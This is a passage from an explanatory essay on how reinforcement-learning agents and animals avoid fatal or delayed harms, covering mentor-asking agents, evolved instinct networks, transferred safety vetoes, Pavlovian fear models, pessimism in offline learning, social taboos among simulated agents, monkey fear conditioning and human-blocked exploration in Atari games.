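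The 2024 agent only had to avoid catastrophe. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions determine what happens next and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. The new agent's average reward per step approaches or exceeds the mentor's over time, and it again asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It relies on a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably recognizing unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. They also suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

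### Learning with nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows a policy it already has. The policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. It earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

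Because reward can change only at a limited rate with distance from a familiar situation, the agent can bound a harm before suffering it. Suppose the policy earns 1 in the familiar situation and its reward can fall by at most 0.5 for each unit of distance. At a distance of 4, the reward can be no lower than -1, but at a distance of 100 it could be as low as -49. The agent can therefore experiment close to the familiar situation but should abstain far from it.

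Liaw and Plaut prove that some such caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always tries its policy on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution is not always enough. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, and every situation is so unfamiliar that the policy might earn 1 or lose 999. An agent that never tries the policy may miss a total reward of 1,000, while one that tries it once may lose 999. The agent can't learn which case it is in by abstaining, so no method does well in both.

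Between these extremes, their agent tries its policy only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and stops where evidence shows the policy does harm. When situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per step relative to the best choices approaches zero. The method works best when a few numbers can describe a situation, because the bound on its loss worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

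The agent has no mentor, but its designer has given it a lot of knowledge. It starts with a policy that works somewhere, and it knows that doing nothing is safe. That isn't true in many situations, such as for a surgeon in the middle of an operation or a vampire bat that will starve after a few nights without blood.

### Does the missing knowledge have to be inborn?

The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment, including one in which the eleventh jump off a cliff leads to paradise. Animals don't have to meet this standard. Their ancestors lived in a narrow range of environments, and an animal in any of them would lose nothing by never testing whether jumping off cliffs is rewarded. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a learner must be born with some fear of what could destroy it.

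An agent can give up this standard without having any specific fear. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give the example of a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always yields a reward of 0.5. The other yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this switch will never happen. Trying the second action is worthwhile at first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the action will ever yield a reward at about 1%, and further tries are no longer worth the reward it would give up. It may then miss the higher reward forever, but it no longer takes the risks of exploring.

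The theorem holds whatever the agent believes at the start, so an innate fear would not keep an asymptotically optimal agent safe. If the agent began with a strong belief that cliffs are deadly, it might jump later and less often, but it would still have to jump again and again. To be safe, an agent must leave some possibilities untested forever. An innate bias can make it do so only if the bias is strong enough to permanently override its drive to explore.

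The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, only that it eventually will be. That could take longer than any animal lives, so the theorem can't show how much harm a learner would suffer in a lifetime, or whether a species of such learners would die out.

If a learner does need to know about a fatal danger before meeting it, it can get that knowledge from a mentor. The agents that ask for help start without knowing which actions are dangerous. They do start with a way to judge whether a situation is familiar, a class of policies to choose from, and a mentor whom their designer trusts. The designer builds in these biases, but they are much less specific than a fear of snakes. They also have to be accurate, because an agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one will not ask for help.

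A mentor can't help an animal that has no time to consult one, so Bolles's argument about predators is more persuasive for owls than for poisonous plants. Such an animal could still learn from milder harms. Plaut and colleagues mention a person who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning, and say that their model doesn't capture this. The rats and mice that ate only a little of a poisoned bait could learn to avoid it in the same way. Learning from milder harms works only if the fatal danger resembles one the animal has survived, and if the animal can recognize the resemblance.

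Human children explore for years in surroundings that their parents have made fairly safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe the parents' aim as letting a child break an arm but not a neck while learning which unknown risks are too dangerous to investigate. They suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of parenting.

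## What do built-in biases gain an artificial agent, and what do they cost?

Parents can make a child's surroundings safer while it explores, but a designer can also build protection into a learner before it first acts. Christopher Watkins listed several kinds of innate knowledge in his 1989 thesis, which introduced Q-learning. According to Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, his list included reward systems, initial policies and values, limits on what these can become, and tendencies to experiment. Researchers have since built many of these into artificial agents, usually one at a time and in small simulated worlds.

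### Evolving an instinct

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) evolved an agent with a fixed instinct and a policy that learns. The agent starts at the centre of a flat area and has to reach one of four goals, which it can't see. Its reward at each step is higher the closer it is to the goal. The area contains four hazard zones, and each step inside one brings a penalty of 10. Eight range-finders measure how close the hazards are.

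Two neural networks control the agent. The policy network changes through reinforcement learning during the agent's lifetime, while the instinct network stays the same. For each direction of movement, the policy network outputs a movement $a_p$. The instinct network outputs its own movement $a_i$ and a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The agent then moves by

$$a = s\,a_p + (1-s)\,a_i$$

The policy has full control at $s=1$, and the instinct does at $s=0$. Suppose $s$ is 0.25, the policy's output is 0.08 to the right, towards a hazard, and the instinct's is 0.05 to the left. The agent then moves about 0.02 to the left.

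A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, produces both networks:

1. Each generation has 480 individuals, each with its own instinct network, starting policy and learning rate.
2. For each of the four goals, an individual explores for 2,000 steps, updates its policy and makes a final attempt without random exploration.
3. Its score is the reward from the final attempts minus all the hazard penalties from exploring.
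4. The best tenth become the parents of the next generation, which consists mostly of mutated copies of them. The offspring inherit nothing that their parents learned.

Selection favours individuals that start out ready to learn well, as in the fruit-fly experiments on prepared learning. In one run that Grbic and Risi describe in detail, the agents first evolved to avoid the hazards and only in later generations evolved to reach the goals.

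Grbic and Risi then tested the evolved agents against several controls. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions of about 4,000 exploratory steps. The score for approaching the goal is better the closer it is to zero.

| Agent | Hazard violations | Score for approaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct network | 0.03 | −11.3 |
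| Random starting policy, no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random starting policy with evolved instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |

The agent with no built-in bias entered hazards about 76 times, while the agent with the instinct network almost never did. But agents without an instinct network were just as safe if evolution had shaped their starting policy, which is also an innate bias. These agents often failed to reach the goals, though their results varied widely. The instinct network therefore had the advantage of letting an agent avoid hazards and still learn where to go.

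The two evolved networks also depended on each other. With the instinct switched off, the evolved policy caused 8.6 violations, far fewer than a random policy did. Much of the agent's ability to avoid violations was therefore in its starting policy. With a random policy, the instinct prevented only slightly more than half of the violations. In a version of the task without hazards, agents with an instinct network took longer to evolve than agents without one.

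### An instinct for a new learner

An instinct that works well only with the policy it was trained with is of limited use to a new learner, and evolving populations takes a lot of computation. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) therefore trained an instinct on a single task and transferred it to other tasks. Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals in a world without hazards. Then they froze the policy, added 24 hazards, and trained an instinct network to intervene when the agent was about to enter one. The instinct also receives the policy's proposed action as an input, so it can correct policies it wasn't trained with.

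An instinct that always intervened would be safe but useless, so its reward has to discourage needless interventions. At each step, it is

$$(1-100h)\times 15\,m\,r$$

where $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, $r$ is the agent's progress towards the goal, and $m$ is the share of control that the instinct leaves to the policy. Suppose the agent makes progress of 0.01. In a safe place, the instinct earns 0.15 if it leaves the policy in full control and 0.075 if it takes over half of the control. Inside a hazard, it loses 14.85 if it has left the policy in full control. The formula relies on the policy usually approaching the goal, because an agent that moved away from the goal inside a hazard would earn the instinct a positive reward.

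Grbic and Risi then combined the instinct with an untrained policy on two new tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In one task, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons. Over about 64,500 training episodes, the agent had a median of 608 hazard collisions, or about one per 106 episodes. In the standard version of this task, which differs from theirs, ordinary methods average about 200 collisions per episode.

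The best control was a policy that had no instinct network but had already trained on a task with hazards. It collided less than an untrained policy but more than the agent with the instinct. In the second task, pushing a box to a target, it had many collisions early in training because nothing stopped its exploratory movements from taking it into hazards. Its knowledge of hazards was part of the same policy that it was now changing.

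The instinct made the agent slower and slightly reduced its reward on the button task. Grbic and Risi suspect that the agent sometimes couldn't move because hazards blocked its way to the button. On the box task, its median reward was similar to the controls'. Grbic and Risi had to tune the instinct's reward to get this balance, and they say that making the trade-off between safety and performance predictable remains to be done.

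The agent also started with a separate set of sensors for detecting hazards, and the hazards looked the same in every task. This bias is even narrower than the rat's tendency to blame tastes for illness, because a rat still has to learn which tastes are dangerous.

### Vetoes from earlier tasks

An agent can also learn what to avoid from tasks it has already learned. An action that is bad in one task may be good in another, but walking into a wall is bad in all of them. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) built a safety bias from actions that are bad across tasks.

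For each earlier task, Karimpanal and colleagues' method measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, as a fraction of the best action's value. If the best action in a given place is worth 0.8 and walking into the wall is worth 0.2, walking into the wall scores 0.75. The method then multiplies the action's average score across tasks by a measure of how consistent its scores are, and classes the action as dangerous if the product is above a threshold. With four tasks, an action that scores 0.75 in all of them gets a product of 0.75, while one that scores 0.75 in a single task and 0 in the rest gets about 0.18. At the threshold of 0.35 used in a simple grid world, only the first would count as dangerous.

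The method learns a separate set of values, called the prior, from these actions. When the agent tries to explore with an action whose prior value is below average for that place, the method rejects it 95% of the time and picks another. It allows the action the other 5% of the time so that the agent can still try everything.

Karimpanal and colleagues also calculated how accurate the prior has to be. Suppose a place offers $A$ actions, of which $U$ are unsafe, the prior recognizes an unsafe action with probability $C$, and the agent uses it with probability $\rho$. The probability of an unsafe exploratory action is then multiplied by

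$$1-\rho\,\frac{AC-U}{A-U}$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and $\rho = 0.95$, this gives:

| Chance that the prior recognizes the unsafe action | Unsafe exploration that remains |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 25% | 100% |

Below 25%, the agent would be safer without the prior. A false alarm causes no direct harm, but it slows learning by ruling out a harmless action. The rule makes false alarms likely because at least one action must rate below average wherever the ratings differ, even if all the actions are safe.

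The prior reduced collisions in three simulated worlds: a grid with walls, an island surrounded by water, and a Safety Gym task with twelve hazards. The agents also learned their new tasks faster. On the Safety Gym task, a method with direct access to the safety rule was much safer than the agents with the prior but learned the task poorly. In the grid world, a method that stayed close to a known safe policy started slightly better but hardly improved.

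Karimpanal and colleagues then tested whether the old prior helped in learning a new one after the walls changed. It was a good starting point when they only added or removed some walls, but slightly worse than starting from nothing when they shifted most of the walls two squares up and two to the right. They measured the prior's prediction errors in these tests, not collisions, but an agent that trusted the old prior would presumably avoid places where walls used to be and walk into the new ones.

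### Choosing what counts as punishing

A designer, or simulated evolution, can change what an agent finds rewarding and let it learn the right behaviour from that, rather than acting directly on its behaviour as instincts and vetoes do. In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world with food and predators, in which each creature inherited a network that judged how good its situation was. This network stayed fixed for life and supplied the rewards from which the creature learned to act. Populations that combined evolution with learning generally survived longer than those with only one.

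Starting in 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward function a designer should give an agent to make it do well by a separate measure, which they called fitness. In one of their simulations, fitness depended only on the share of the agent's life spent without hunger, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Of the many reward functions they tried, the best penalized thirst as well as hunger. Thirst did not reduce fitness by itself, but it led to hunger later, so penalizing it gave the agent an earlier signal. The taste of quinine similarly gave the fruit flies an early signal of a loss of offspring that they would never see.

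A built-in penalty for an early signal of harm is the clearest way for a bias to deal with a delayed penalty, and an animal's inborn dislike of bitterness works the same way. It requires a reliable early signal, which the designer must have identified or evolution must have selected animals to avoid. If the signal stops predicting harm, the agent will keep avoiding it because it still gets the built-in penalty.

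Choosing rewards in this way is still mostly a research idea for larger AI systems. Mineault and colleagues list two versions of it among the ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's reward functions, and the other is to train AI systems in a sequence of conditions that imitates evolution. They describe many of the proposals on their list as embryonic.

### Keeping pain separate from reward

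Most reinforcement learners add rewards and penalties together, so a place with a reward of 10 and a penalty of 8 counts as mildly good. If the reward rises to 20, the place counts as very good, although it is just as dangerous. In 2017 Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour proposed MaxPain, a method that learns about rewards and punishments separately and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. Mahajan and Seymour explain that this keeps later rewards, however large, from overwriting what the agent has learned about pain.

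Other researchers have since applied this method to robots. According to Mahajan and Seymour, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot learned to find its way through mazes using a laser scanner or camera images. Learning to avoid pain early helped it reach its goals later. The built-in part is very general, since the robot still has to learn from experience which places are painful.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, added an innate reaction to this separate memory of pain. Their agent combines two kinds of learning that psychologists distinguish. In instrumental learning, it learns what its actions achieve. In Pavlovian learning, it learns which situations predict pain, and this prediction automatically favours withdrawal, whether or not withdrawing is useful. If $Q$ is the learned value of an action and $V_p$ is the pain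 that the agent expects in its present situation, the action's strength is

$$(1-\omega)\,Q + \omega V_p \ \text{ for withdrawing}, \qquad (1-\omega)\,Q \ \text{ for anything else}$$

The number $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence fear has. Suppose advancing has a value of 0.5, withdrawing has a value of 0.3, and the expected pain is 0.4. At $\omega=0.1$, advancing is stronger (0.45 against 0.31). At $\omega=0.5$, withdrawing is stronger (0.35 against 0.25), even though the agent has learned that advancing is better.

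Mahajan and colleagues tested this agent in a grid world where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and each painful square gave a penalty of 0.1. The agent moved in the wrong direction 10% of the time. A fixed $\omega$ of up to 0.5 reduced total pain over 1,000 episodes but increased the number of steps the agent needed. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. It avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal. An episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, so it wandered for longer and accumulated more pain.

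Fear could also prevent the agent from discovering something good. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1, and the right arm led to a reward of 1 beyond painful squares that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. Without fear, the agent chose the two arms about equally often. As the fear parameter $\omega$ increased, it learned less about the value of the right arm, which was slightly better even after discounting.

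The researchers' solution was to let fear depend on surprise. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, and $\omega$ is proportional to this average, up to a maximum of 1, so the agent is cautious while outcomes are hard to predict and becomes bolder as it learns. This agent was almost as safe as the one with $\omega$ fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. However, the researchers tuned the rule separately for each simulated world, and they claim only that at least one setting reduces the trade-off.

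There is indirect evidence that people adjust their fear in this way. Twenty-eight volunteers in virtual reality had to touch or back away from coloured jellyfish to avoid electric shocks. A model in which fear changed with uncertainty fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with constant fear. Simpler measures of the volunteers' behaviour showed no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to noise.

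Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary learner with a stronger dislike of punishment might behave similarly to one with a separate fear system, and they do not claim that a learner needs the separate system. A 2026 successor, *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation*, applies the combination to navigation and uses features of radio signals as the cues that trigger fast reactions. According to that paper, it is still unclear how the two kinds of learning interact to shape decisions.

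### Expecting the worst

All of these biases require a person or an earlier process to identify what is dangerous. Pessimism requires much less, because the agent assumes that an uncertain action will turn out badly.

One version concerns the agent's own future choices. Q-learning assumes that the agent will always choose the best available action later, so a dangerous place is harmless as long as it has a safe way out. Mahajan and Seymour describe a variant in which the value of a place is instead a mixture of its best and worst actions:

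$$V = (1-\beta)\max_a Q(a) + \beta \min_a Q(a)$$

On a path along a cliff, an agent can walk on, which is worth 0, or step off, which is worth −100. The path is worth 0 with $\beta=0$ and −10 with $\beta=0.1$. Suppose the agent starts in a house, where it can stay inside, which is worth 0, or go to the path. With $\beta=0.1$ the house is worth −1, so the pessimism has spread to a place away from the cliff. Psychologists have used this model to explain how anxious people come to fear situations far from any threat. The same spread could keep an artificial agent out of large areas because they lead to a danger it could easily avoid.

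Another version lowers the agent's estimates for actions it knows little about. This is especially useful in offline learning, where an agent learns from recordings and can't test its guesses. A common approach is to subtract an amount from each action's average reward that shrinks as the number of recorded examples $n$ grows, such as $c/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose $c$ is 10, one action earned an average of 5 in 400 recordings, and another earned an average of 8 in only 4. Their estimates become 4.5 and 3, so the agent chooses the first action.

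In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Anqi Li and colleagues found that this kind of pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the recorded rewards are wrong. They trained agents on standard sets of recordings after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and many of the agents still performed well and safely. This happens because a pessimistic agent tries to stay in situations that the recordings cover. If recordings of a hopping robot end when it falls over, the agent can stay in familiar situations for long only by keeping the robot upright.

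An agent can therefore avoid some harms without being penalized for them, which would be very useful when penalties are sparse. But its safety depends on the recordings as much as on its pessimism. If the recordings included many long runs in which the robot lay on the floor, that position would be familiar too, and pessimism wouldn't discourage it. Pessimism also can't protect an agent from an action that is common in the recordings and causes harm only rarely or much later, because that action looks familiar and safe.

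Pessimism has a further drawback for an agent that explores, because whatever the agent avoids stays unfamiliar. Mahajan and Seymour compare low initial values to neophobia, the fear of new things. But animals approach a new object, retreat and approach again, which a single fixed bias in the initial values can't explain. The two researchers favour recent models in which an animal switches between bold and cautious values depending on how threatened it believes it is.

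### The harm in training a bias

A bias can reduce the harm a learner suffers because others have already been harmed. Each generation in Grbic and Risi's evolutionary experiment took $480 \times 4 \times 2{,}000 = 3.84$ million exploratory steps. If the first generation entered hazards as often as the agent with a random policy and no instinct, it committed about 73,000 violations. Each later learner with the evolved policy and instinct avoids about 76 violations, so it would take about 960 such learners to avoid as many violations as the first generation alone committed.

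The transferable instinct was also learned from collisions with hazards, and Grbic and Risi say it should be trained where mistakes are acceptable, such as in a simulator. Mahajan and colleagues first trained their agent in the same grid world with only punishments, to teach it how to withdraw. This earlier training stands in for evolution, and the pain they report comes only from the later learning. Karimpanal and colleagues derive their vetoes from earlier tasks, which an agent had to learn without vetoes.

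Moving harm into training is worthwhile if the training takes place in a simulator or if many copies of the agent use the result. It doesn't help the first learner in a world that nobody can simulate, and it works only if the dangers in training resemble the later ones. Both of Grbic and Risi's experiments assumed that the same kinds of state were hazardous in every task. Mahajan and Seymour conclude more generally that innate priors help early in learning but can become harmful if the agent applies them too widely or can't update them when its environment becomes safer.

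Some loss of efficiency may be unavoidable even when the bias is accurate. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical work in which stricter safety limits slow reward learning, and other work that proves a trade-off between sensitivity to risk and the amount of experience a learner needs. They suggest that animals may face the same trade-off.

### Rare and late penalties

In all of these experiments on instinct networks, vetoes and Pavlovian fear, the agent received a penalty immediately every time it entered a hazard or hit a wall, so none of them isolates the effect of sparse or delayed penalties. The results show that a built-in bias can prevent harms whose causes are obvious. Whether it would help as much when the cause is hard to find depends on how the agent acquires the bias.

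Evolution should handle delayed penalties well. The score in Grbic and Risi's genetic algorithm adds up all the penalties from exploring, so a penalty counts equally whether it arrives immediately or a hundred steps later, without the algorithm having to identify which step caused it. Rare penalties are harder for evolution to handle. If a careless individual suffered a penalty on only one step in 10,000, it would have a 45% chance of completing its 8,000 exploratory steps without any, and selection could not then distinguish it from a careful one. A larger population or more generations would be needed to reveal the difference.

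The transferable instinct would have more trouble with delayed penalties because it is also learned by reinforcement, so it would discount a late penalty and still have to trace it to its cause. The vetoes use long-run values, so they could cover delayed harm, but only if the agent had already traced that harm to its cause in earlier tasks. In both cases, the bias would spare the later learner the credit assignment problem, but earlier learning would still have to solve it.

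Fear that depends on surprise could fail when penalties are rare. With Mahajan and colleagues' settings for their first grid world, the running average of surprise shrinks by 6% at each uneventful update, so after fifty it is about 5% of its earlier value. Rewards can't cancel the agent's separate memory of pain, but harmless visits gradually weaken it too. If a place causes pain once in several hundred visits, the agent will have lost most of its fear before the next pain.

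*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* describes a test that comes closer to sparse penalties, in which an agent walks through a simulated street scene and death ends the run without any penalty. The researchers teach the agent fear by showing it a few short sequences of images that lead to danger, and it then produces its own penalty when its situation resembles them. They report that it learned to avoid death and complete the task. Changing the level at which the fear became active produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. However, the agent gets its fear from examples rather than from evolution, and the test provides little evidence about delayed penalties because the danger is close to the act that causes it.

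A direct test would be simple to set up in any of these simulated worlds. An experimenter could delay the penalty for entering a hazard by a hundred steps, or apply it on only one visit in a hundred, and count how often agents with and without the bias entered the hazard before learning to avoid it. Giving some agents a bias towards the wrong cue would also show how much harm a mistaken instinct causes when the evidence against it arrives slowly.

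## Can warnings from others replace an innate bias?

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) delayed a harm by a hundred steps, although their main aim was to explain why human societies have so many pointless rules. Their agents had no innate bias about which foods were dangerous, but in some conditions were rewarded for punishing others that ate the wrong ones.

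Eight agents at a time moved around a small two-dimensional world full of berries, each with its own neural network that started with random weights. The berries came in 24 colours, and eating one earned 4 points. The pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate one. From then on, every berry earned the agent 1 point instead of 4, and nothing on the screen showed that it was ill.

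Agents could also fire a beam at each other. A hit normally cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rules.** Agents had nothing to gain from firing at each other.
- **One taboo.** An agent that ate a pink berry changed colour in the view of the other agents, though not in its own. Any agent that hit it gained 15 points instead of losing 20, and the hit removed the mark.
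- **Two taboos.** Agents also changed colour after eating one harmless kind of berry. The researchers call this extra taboo a "silly rule".

### Would avoiding the poison have paid?

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the pink berries and spent as much time poisoned late in training as early on. Discounting could in principle explain this, because an agent that gives distant losses little weight may be right to eat the berry.

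The agents' discount factor was 0.99. Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps and the poison lasts until the end of the episode, which is 1,000 steps long. It then loses 3 points on each berry from the hundredth step on, and its discounted loss is

$$3\,(0.99^{100} + 0.99^{110} + 0.99^{120} + \dots) = \frac{3 \times 0.99^{100}}{1-0.99^{10}} \approx 11$$

The pink berry itself earns only 4 points, so the agents would have done better by avoiding it. This would be true even if they had found a berry only every twenty steps, since the loss would then be about 6 points. The agents therefore failed to learn a behavior that would have increased their own discounted return.

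The learning problem was hard partly because the penalty was delayed and sparse. An agent that ate one berry every ten steps would eat about nine more after a poisonous one before the poison took effect. An agent that chose berries at random would eat about four pink ones in an episode, but only the first would do any harm, because the later ones could not make it any more poisoned.

The training method also made the problem harder. The networks learned from sequences of 100 steps, so no sequence could contain both a pink berry and the first reduced reward. Value estimates for the steps in between could have passed the penalty back to the berry in stages, but only if the network's memory had kept a record of the berry, and training on such short sequences has no direct way to teach that. The result therefore shows that these agents could not trace the poisoning to the berries, but a method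 that learns from whole episodes, such as RUDDER, might have done better.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, varied the delay from 50 to 150 steps but used these runs only to compare one taboo with two. Running agents with no taboo and a delay of 50 steps would be a useful test, because a single training sequence could then include both the berry and its effect.

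### Punishment that comes before the poison

The agents did learn to avoid pink berries when eating them was taboo. Other agents could punish them soon after the meal, and a punished agent lost 35 points for eating a berry worth 4. Ignoring discounting, eating the berry no longer brings a net gain on average once other agents punish about one such meal in nine.

The agents first had to learn to punish. They began by firing at random and soon learned to leave unmarked agents alone. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, and they started eating fewer taboo berries only after that. After this early learning, groups with a taboo earned more in total than groups without one, even though each hit on a marked agent lowered the group's total by a net 20 points.

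The pointless taboo helped by giving agents more practice at punishing. With two taboo berries, more agents broke the rules, so the others had more chances to learn how to punish them. An agent can use this skill to enforce any taboo, but it has to learn to avoid each kind of berry separately. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two, and divided training into ten periods. Populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. By the end of training, they no longer clearly earned more.

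Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth ($r = -0.79$). Among those with two taboos, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. Köster and colleagues also placed single agents in an empty room with one berry and timed how long they took to reach it. Agents trained with two taboos avoided the pink berry more than those trained with one, so they had learned something about the berry itself, not just to move around less.

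### Who knew that the berry was poisonous?

The agents could avoid the poison without ever learning what it did. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they chose which berries would get an agent marked for eating them, and that they made it rewarding to punish marked agents. That reward is an innate bias, though a much more general one than a fear of pink berries. The knowledge about pink berries was in the marking rule. If agents had been marked only for eating a harmless berry, they would presumably have learned to avoid that one and kept eating the poison.

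Human societies have acquired similar rules without a designer. The 2020 paper gives the example of Latin American groups that add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, a vitamin that prevents pellagra, a slow-developing and potentially fatal disease. People who follow the custom generally can't explain it except as a tradition. It protects them from a disease whose cause they could hardly discover by themselves, although other people probably suffered from pellagra before the custom spread.

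Sharing warnings can greatly reduce the total harm. In the earlier example of fifty kinds of poisonous mushroom with nothing in common, a learner on its own has to eat each kind once, so a hundred learners would suffer 5,000 illnesses. If they shared every discovery immediately and believed each other, they would suffer fifty. But a learner still has to fall ill from each kind and identify the cause, so the group needs at least one member that can solve the credit assignment problem.

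### Monkeys that watched films

The artificial agents learned a taboo by breaking it and being punished, but monkeys can learn from a warning before they make any mistake. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory are usually not afraid of snakes, but most become afraid after watching a wild-born monkey react to one. *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) tested whether monkeys could learn to fear anything in this way.

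Researchers filmed two monkeys that were frightened by a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the films to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers, so each monkey's frightened behavior was identical in both versions. Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys, which had no experience of snakes or flowers, watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

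To test for fear, the experimenters put a treat behind an open box containing a toy snake, flowers or a wooden block. They timed for up to a minute how long a monkey took to reach over the box, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Before the films, both groups reached quickly over everything. Afterwards, the monkeys that had seen fear of snakes hesitated at the toy snakes and became distressed, while those that had seen fear of flowers still reached over the flowers without trouble.

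In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films showing both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw a monkey that seemed afraid of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group came to fear the crocodile, while the second came to fear neither toy. Both groups saw the same toys and the same amount of fear, so sensitization can't explain the difference.

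The flowers were probably noticeable enough to learn about, since they were brighter than the snakes, at least to human eyes. In a related experiment, Cook and Mineka found that monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as fast as they learned to use toy snakes. These findings make the monkey experiments stronger evidence for preparedness than most of the experiments that paired pictures with shocks in people. Davey's explanation, that people already expect something bad to follow snakes, is also hard to apply to the monkeys, because they had never heard stories about snakes. Mineka and Cook (1995) replied to Davey in *Expectancy bias as sole or partial account of selective associations* that his account and the evolutionary one mostly concern different levels of explanation. An evolved bias could work through an expectation.

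The experiments have weaknesses. The screen blocked the experimenters' view, so they could not systematically check how the monkeys reacted to the films. The last test came only two to five days after the final session, although in earlier experiments at the same laboratory, fear of snakes lasted at least three months. In the first experiment, some results from a second test of fear fell just short of statistical significance.

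It is also unclear exactly what the monkeys were prepared to fear. Cook and Mineka found little direct evidence that crocodiles had preyed on rhesus monkeys, and suggest that wild monkeys' fear of crocodiles may have spread from their fear of snakes. The frightened monkeys in the films were all originally reacting to a snake, so their movements may have suited a long, low object better than a rabbit. Filming a monkey frightened by something of a different shape would test this.

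### What a selective learner can miss

In Edge's *The Genome Changes Everything*, the science writer Matt Ridley describes monkeys' fear of snakes as an instinct that needs a social trigger. He argues that a monkey could hardly learn the fear from snakes themselves, because a bad experience with one would be fatal. This overstates the danger, since a monkey can survive a bite or escape one. But warnings spare it the risk, and they can work quickly. In later experiments, Mineka and Cook found that monkeys acquired a significant fear of snakes after a single session of watching other monkeys.

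A warning from another animal creates its own credit assignment problem, because the frightened animal could be reacting to anything nearby. A readiness to suspect snakes narrows the possibilities. But a monkey with this bias may ignore a correct warning about a danger its ancestors never faced. For example, the films would not have taught the monkeys to avoid the flowers even if the flowers had been deadly.

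Köster's agents could learn to avoid any kind of berry, because each agent received the penalty just after eating it. They didn't need a bias towards pink, but they had to make many mistakes before they learned. A social warning can therefore replace an innate fear of a particular thing, but the learner still needs a way to work out what the warning is about.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

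A person who watches an artificial agent can make the meaning of a warning much clearer by blocking a dangerous act at the moment the agent tries it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, developed a scheme in which the agent doesn't have to judge when to ask for help, as the agents with mentors do:

1. A person watches every step. If the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
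2. The program records each situation and action, and whether the person blocked it.
3. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions.
4. The Blocker takes over from the person and oversees the agent permanently.

The researchers tried this on three Atari games, with two team members overseeing the agents for the first 4.5 hours. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

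| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | With human and then automatic blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, against one per 200 without oversight |

Like Grbic and Risi's instinct network, the Blocker stays fixed while the agent learns and can override the agent's actions. The instinct network had to learn from collisions with hazards, but the Blocker for Pong learned from 120 attempted catastrophes, all of which the overseer had stopped. It also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had already learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

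Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the reason was forgetting, as in Lipton and colleagues' experiments. Even after an agent mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. A learner that can forget may therefore need permanent protection, even after many warnings.

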